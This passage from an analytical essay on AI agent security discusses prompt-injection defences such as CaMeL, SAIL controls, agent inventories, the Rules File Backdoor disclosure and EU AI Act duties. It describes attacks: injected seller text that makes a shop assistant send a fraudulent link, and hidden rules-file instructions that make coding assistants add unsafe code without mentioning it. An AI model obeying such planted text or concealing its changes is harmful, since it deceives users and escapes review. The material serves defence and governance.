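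CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, takes the idea further. In the shop, one model would see only the customer's question and write a short program to find her order, read its status and reply. A second model would read the order record but have no access to tools. Ordinary code would run the program, track where each piece of data came from, and check the shop's rules before every action. The seller's note therefore could not add a refund or an email to the plan. It could still make the second model report a false status, so the shop would need a rule about what may appear in the reply. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in an agent benchmark while providing provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

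SAIL already contains much of what the critics want. Pillar Security's *Unrestricted API/Tool Invocation*, an entry in the first version, called for minimal permissions and an explicit list of allowed tools. The second version goes into more detail. Pillar Security's *Sandbox Not Enabled or Inadequate Isolation* recommends sandboxes that deny access by default and filter outgoing network traffic. Pillar Security's *Privilege Amplification via Confused-Deputy Agent* deals with an agent that has wider access than the person using it, and gives a simple rule:

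effective permissions = agent's permissions ∩ user's permissions

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in both sets. In the shop, this limits the order search to the logged-in customer's own orders.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about which controls to rely on. SAIL's two main entries on prompt injection list input checks, intent classification, monitoring and other measures without indicating that carefully worded text can get past some of them but not others. Neither recommends CaMeL's separation of planning from reading. Pillar Security's *Build your AI Security roadmap with the SAIL 2.0 framework* (2026) also describes fixed lists of permitted and forbidden actions as only a starting point. That is true, but Harang's complaint about the order of OWASP's remedies applies here too.

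However, limits on access can't replace output checks. The assistant is allowed to write to customers, so it can pass on the seller's fraudulent link without exceeding its permissions. The guardrail against this is a fixed rule that blocks outside links, which doesn't require judging anyone's intent. The shop should therefore use fixed rules wherever it can write them, whether inside a guardrail or outside it.

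### What the controls cost

False alarms are a serious problem with filters because attacks are rare. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 messages a day, ten of them attacks, and its filter catches nine of the ten but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would block about 100 innocent messages, so more than 90% of the blocked messages would be innocent. Loosening the filter would let more attacks through. Filters can also slow the conversation, especially if one has to check the whole reply before the customer sees any of it.

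Restricting an agent makes it less useful. Microsoft runs a cloud maintenance agent with narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and human approval for changes. After a year, Microsoft concluded that "restriction is only half the answer", because the authority the agent needs to do its work also makes it risky. But Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that companies are giving agents new abilities faster than they are adapting their permission systems.

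Human approval can fail when a reviewer gets too many requests. In Pillar Security's *Human Approval Fatigue / HITL Overload*, a reviewer facing dozens of routine requests approves them all, including one that gives an outside tool permission to change files. An attacker can deliberately trigger this many requests. Approval also protects only the actions that require it. Less than three months after the Amazon Q incident, AWS acknowledged in its bulletin *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that some commands could open a malicious file without a person's confirmation.

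SAIL addresses this by matching controls to risk. Pillar Security's *Missing Autonomy-Level Classification* recommends stricter approval, authorization and sandboxing for agents that act with less supervision. The shop could let its assistant look up a customer's own orders without approval and reserve staff approval for refunds over $100, where a mistake costs enough to justify the wait.

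## How companies should govern AI and who answers for failures

The online shop knows what its one assistant can do, but a large company may have hundreds of agents, including some that employees set up without telling anyone. The company can't match controls to risk for agents it doesn't know about. Karliner's advice on governing AI starts from this problem. It appears in three blog posts from 2026, one he wrote alone and two he wrote with colleagues, which mix practical advice with advertising for Pillar.

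### What to know about each agent

*Introducing* (Karliner, 2026), the most openly commercial of the three, launched a Pillar product that monitors coding agents, the assistants that write and run code on programmers' computers. In it, Karliner listed five questions that he believes security teams cannot answer: which agents run in the company, what they can access, what they do while running, whether their connections reach live systems with working credentials, and whether their behavior suggests that someone has hijacked them.

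Two months later, Cohen and Karliner (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, asked for similar information about every agent: what it connects to, what permissions it holds and how it normally behaves. They also wanted controls that specify which agent may do what, and records that let a company reconstruct events. Sarig and Karliner (2026), in *Securing the Agentic Workforce*, summarized the rule for permissions as "authorize every action, not just every session."

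These posts don't settle who should own an agent. Karliner's co-founder did so earlier: Sarig (2025), in *AI Asset Inventory*, recommended recording a business owner and a technical owner for each system. In the shop, the head of customer service could decide whether the assistant should issue refunds at all, and the lead programmer could change its permissions or switch it off. The shop's record might look like this:

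| What to record | The shop's assistant | Who recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Order database, handbook, payment system | Cohen and Karliner |
| Permissions | Read the logged-in customer's orders; refund up to $100 | Cohen and Karliner |
| Normal behavior | About 20 refunds a day, most of them under $40 | Cohen and Karliner |
| Credentials | A key to the payment system that works only for refunds | Karliner |
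| Owners | Head of customer service; lead programmer | Sarig |

A large company also needs someone to maintain the whole list. Sarig (2025), in *Redefining Security Roles for the AI Era*, makes the chief information security officer responsible for AI inventories. That makes sense for keeping records, but security staff are badly placed to decide how generous a refund policy should be, so each agent still needs its business owner.

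Karliner mentions logs for investigating incidents but doesn't say what they should contain. To work out how the $900 refund happened, the shop would need the customer's message, the text the application retrieved, the model's refund request and the payment system's response. Such logs contain personal data, so the shop would also have to limit who can read them and decide when to delete them.

The description of normal behavior is the least dependable part of the record. A sudden run of 300 refunds would stand out, but the dishonest seller's fraudulent link might not, because the assistant sends customers links every day. Cohen and Karliner warn that an attacker who uses an agent's existing routine looks normal to traditional detection systems. A system that compares behavior with a baseline could miss the attacker for the same reason. Recorded limits do not always hold either. Karliner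 wrote a post in July 2026 about agents that escape their sandboxes.

### Where the advice turns into a pitch

A company can use all of this advice without buying anything from Pillar. The posts become a sales pitch when they describe what only a specialized product could do. Sarig and Karliner argue that the most dangerous failures begin in an agent's reasoning, so security teams must see that reasoning in real time. They then present Pillar's platform, which they say intervenes in under 100 milliseconds. But a model's written reasoning may leave out what led to its action, and the shop can refuse a $900 refund without reading that reasoning.

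They also write that "the fix isn't more access control", which goes too far, since limiting the shop's order search to the customer's own orders is access control.

OpenAI, which sells agents, supports their rule about authorizing actions. Its *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what the agent is allowed to do there. The guide makes the customer's security team responsible for checking on whose behalf an agent acts and keeping its tasks within bounds. OpenAI benefits when customers accept these duties, because it is then responsible for less.

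The main case in *The Agent Economy* supports a more modest conclusion than Cohen and Karliner draw. In February 2026, an AI agent under human direction attacked the automated systems that several open-source projects use to build and release software. It stole sensitive data 11 minutes after first running its code. In March, a group called TeamPCP used access left over from that attack to put credential-stealing code into official releases of Trivy, a security scanner made by Karliner's former employer, Aqua Security. The group then used a credential stolen in that second attack to compromise LiteLLM, a tool that Cohen and Karliner say is present in 36% of AI cloud environments.

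They conclude that the usual model of an attack, in which an intruder must first break in, fails because a hijacked agent is already inside. That would be true of a hijacked agent, but these attackers had to break in, and they spread through credentials that nobody had canceled in time. The case is better evidence for recording credentials and canceling them quickly.

### Why the inventory comes first

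A company has to know that an agent exists before it can assign it permissions and an owner or log what it does. "You can't protect what you can't see," Sarig told Refresh Miami. Security specialists outside Pillar agree. *A Zero Trust Approach to AI Asset Inventory* (Dalmet, 2026) uses almost the same words to state the founding rule of zero trust, an approach to security that trusts no user or device by default. Pillar Security's *The New Insider* says that almost no company keeps a list of its agents, although every company keeps one of its staff.

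Sarig's example is a trial at a Fortune 300 company. Pillar scanned more than 30,000 code repositories and found 8,000 AI models and 400 AI systems that the security team did not know about. This is a vendor's account of one unnamed customer, and it doesn't include how many of the models were in use. Sarig notes in *AI Asset Inventory* that data scientists create and abandon dozens of experimental models, many of which never reach a live product. The 400 systems are probably the more important finding, but the account omits the most useful number, which is how many of them could spend money or change live data.

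Keeping such a list up to date by hand may soon be impossible. Sarig (2026), in *The Audit Window*, cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company will use more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. The forecast may be much too high, since it would put 75 million agents in those 500 companies, 25 times the three million that Sarig and Karliner gave as the world total in April 2026. But even 1% of it would mean 1,500 agents per company, and Sarig thinks spreadsheets and interviews already fail at about 100 agents that change every week.

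Companies can start looking for AI agents with tools they already have, by searching their code for AI libraries, checking their cloud accounts and looking through network records for traffic to AI providers. These searches will miss some agents because, as Sarig and Karliner point out, agents on employees' computers often bypass the company's network controls and never appear in its cloud identity system. This is a fair argument for buying a specialized discovery tool, though a small company could ask its staff instead.

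Cohen and Karliner also suggest starting with a list of every agent that can change live systems, which is more manageable than a complete inventory. A company can fix problems it already knows about, such as a refund limit that exists only in the system prompt, before it finishes the list.

### The Rules File Backdoor

A list of agents can still omit the files that shape their behavior. Programmers give coding assistants standing instructions in shared configuration files called rules files, and often use ones that strangers have published. Karliner (2025) reported in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* that an attacker could use instructions hidden from human readers in a rules file to make the assistant write unsafe code. The file would affect everyone who used the assistant on that project and could spread through copies of the project.

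SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file* reported that both assistants followed the hidden instructions in Pillar's demonstration and neither mentioned the added code in its reply. A company that kept only the chat history would have had no record of the change. Karliner reported no real victims.

Pillar told Cursor about the problem on February 26, 2025. Cursor replied the next day that it was investigating, and on March 6 it decided that the risk was the users' responsibility. Pillar sent more details and a demonstration on March 7, but Cursor held to its position on March 8. GitHub, which Pillar contacted on March 12, answered the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. Karliner published the finding on March 18. (The Hacker News mistakenly dates the disclosures to 2024.)

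The vendors had a reasonable case. Users choose which rules files to install and which code to accept, and a vendor often can't tell a malicious instruction from an unusual company policy. The code that Pillar's test added was also visible in the finished file, so a careful programmer could have found it even though the assistant hadn't mentioned it.

But users could not see the hidden text in a rules file, even when they checked a proposed change to the file on GitHub's own review page. Reading the finished code is a weaker safeguard, because a subtle flaw is much harder to spot than an unexpected addition. Karliner also points to automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's recommendations without enough scrutiny. Programmers are less likely to review every line carefully when an assistant writes most of their code, and vendors sell these assistants partly as a way to save that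 effort.

A common principle in accident law holds responsible whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. By that standard, vendors should reveal hidden text, because one change to their software protects every user, and otherwise each user would have to find a way to detect the text. Users should decide whether to trust a file's source and whether to accept the code, since only they know what their project needs.

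GitHub moved toward this division on May 1, 2025, when its website began showing a warning on files that contain hidden text. Karliner credits Pillar's research for the change. The warning helps people who view a file on GitHub's site, but people who get the file elsewhere may never see it, and it doesn't stop an assistant from following the file's instructions.

Karliner recommends four countermeasures:

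- audit existing rules files for hidden text and odd formatting
- review AI configuration files as strictly as executable code
- use tools that detect suspicious rules files and signs of tampering in AI-written code
- check AI-written code for unexpected additions, such as links to outside resources

All four are jobs for the user. Karliner criticized the vendors for placing such attacks outside their responsibility but did not say what they should do. He concluded that companies must adopt their own controls, which is sensible advice for a company that can't wait for its vendors. Pillar offers a free scanner for rules files.

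### What the EU's AI Act asks of each side

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with this year's changes marked, defines these roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority. The shop is probably both, because it built its assistant on a rented model and uses the assistant in its own business. The model's developer has separate duties. This fits Karliner's view that companies can't leave the safety of their applications to whoever made the model.

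The shop's duties under the Act are fairly light. As Sarig explains in *The Audit Window*, since August 2, 2026, providers have had to let people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The heavier duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A refund assistant or a coding assistant would not normally count as high-risk, so the Act does not settle Pillar's dispute with Cursor and GitHub. It does show how legislators divide responsibility where they think failures could do the most harm.

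Providers of high-risk systems must meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so they could not answer a report like Pillar's just by telling users to review the output. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and that support arguably includes a way to see hidden text.

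These duties resemble Karliner's advice about monitoring and logs, but the Act also requires deployers to share what they learn. If a deployer has reason to believe a system presents a risk, it must suspend the system and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. Karliner's three posts focus on how a company should respond internally.

Companies still have time to prepare because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk AI in July 2026. Deployers' duties now begin on December 2, 2027, for uses such as recruitment and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

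The July changes also specified what original providers must share. A company that changes an AI system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes over as its provider. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the original provider must then tell the company about known limitations and failure modes, which could include a weakness like the one Pillar reported. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

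CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often far more complex than the Act's fixed roles suggest. The stranger who publishes a free rules file is one example. Article 25 requires written agreements between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, but it exempts people who publish tools and components under a free, open-source license. A company that downloads such a file may therefore have no supplier to hold to account, so it has a strong reason to follow Karliner's advice and review the file like code.

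Some deployers make the opposite mistake to Cursor and GitHub. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes companies that think compliance is "the vendor's job". If the vendor also expects its customers to check, the checking may not get done.

Agents that act on their own are the hardest case. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, considers a general assistant connected to a company's systems. It might start contributing to high-risk work, such as choosing between job applicants, although nobody deployed it for that. The rule on changed purposes fits poorly because it assumes someone decided to make the change, and Schnurr suggests further official guidance may be needed. He also warns against setting the threshold too low, since a company could then become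 a provider just because its HR staff asked an assistant to summarize résumés.

The records Karliner recommends would at least help a company notice a change in how its AI system is used. If the company found in its logs that an office assistant had begun ranking job applicants, it could stop that use or prepare to meet the provider's duties.
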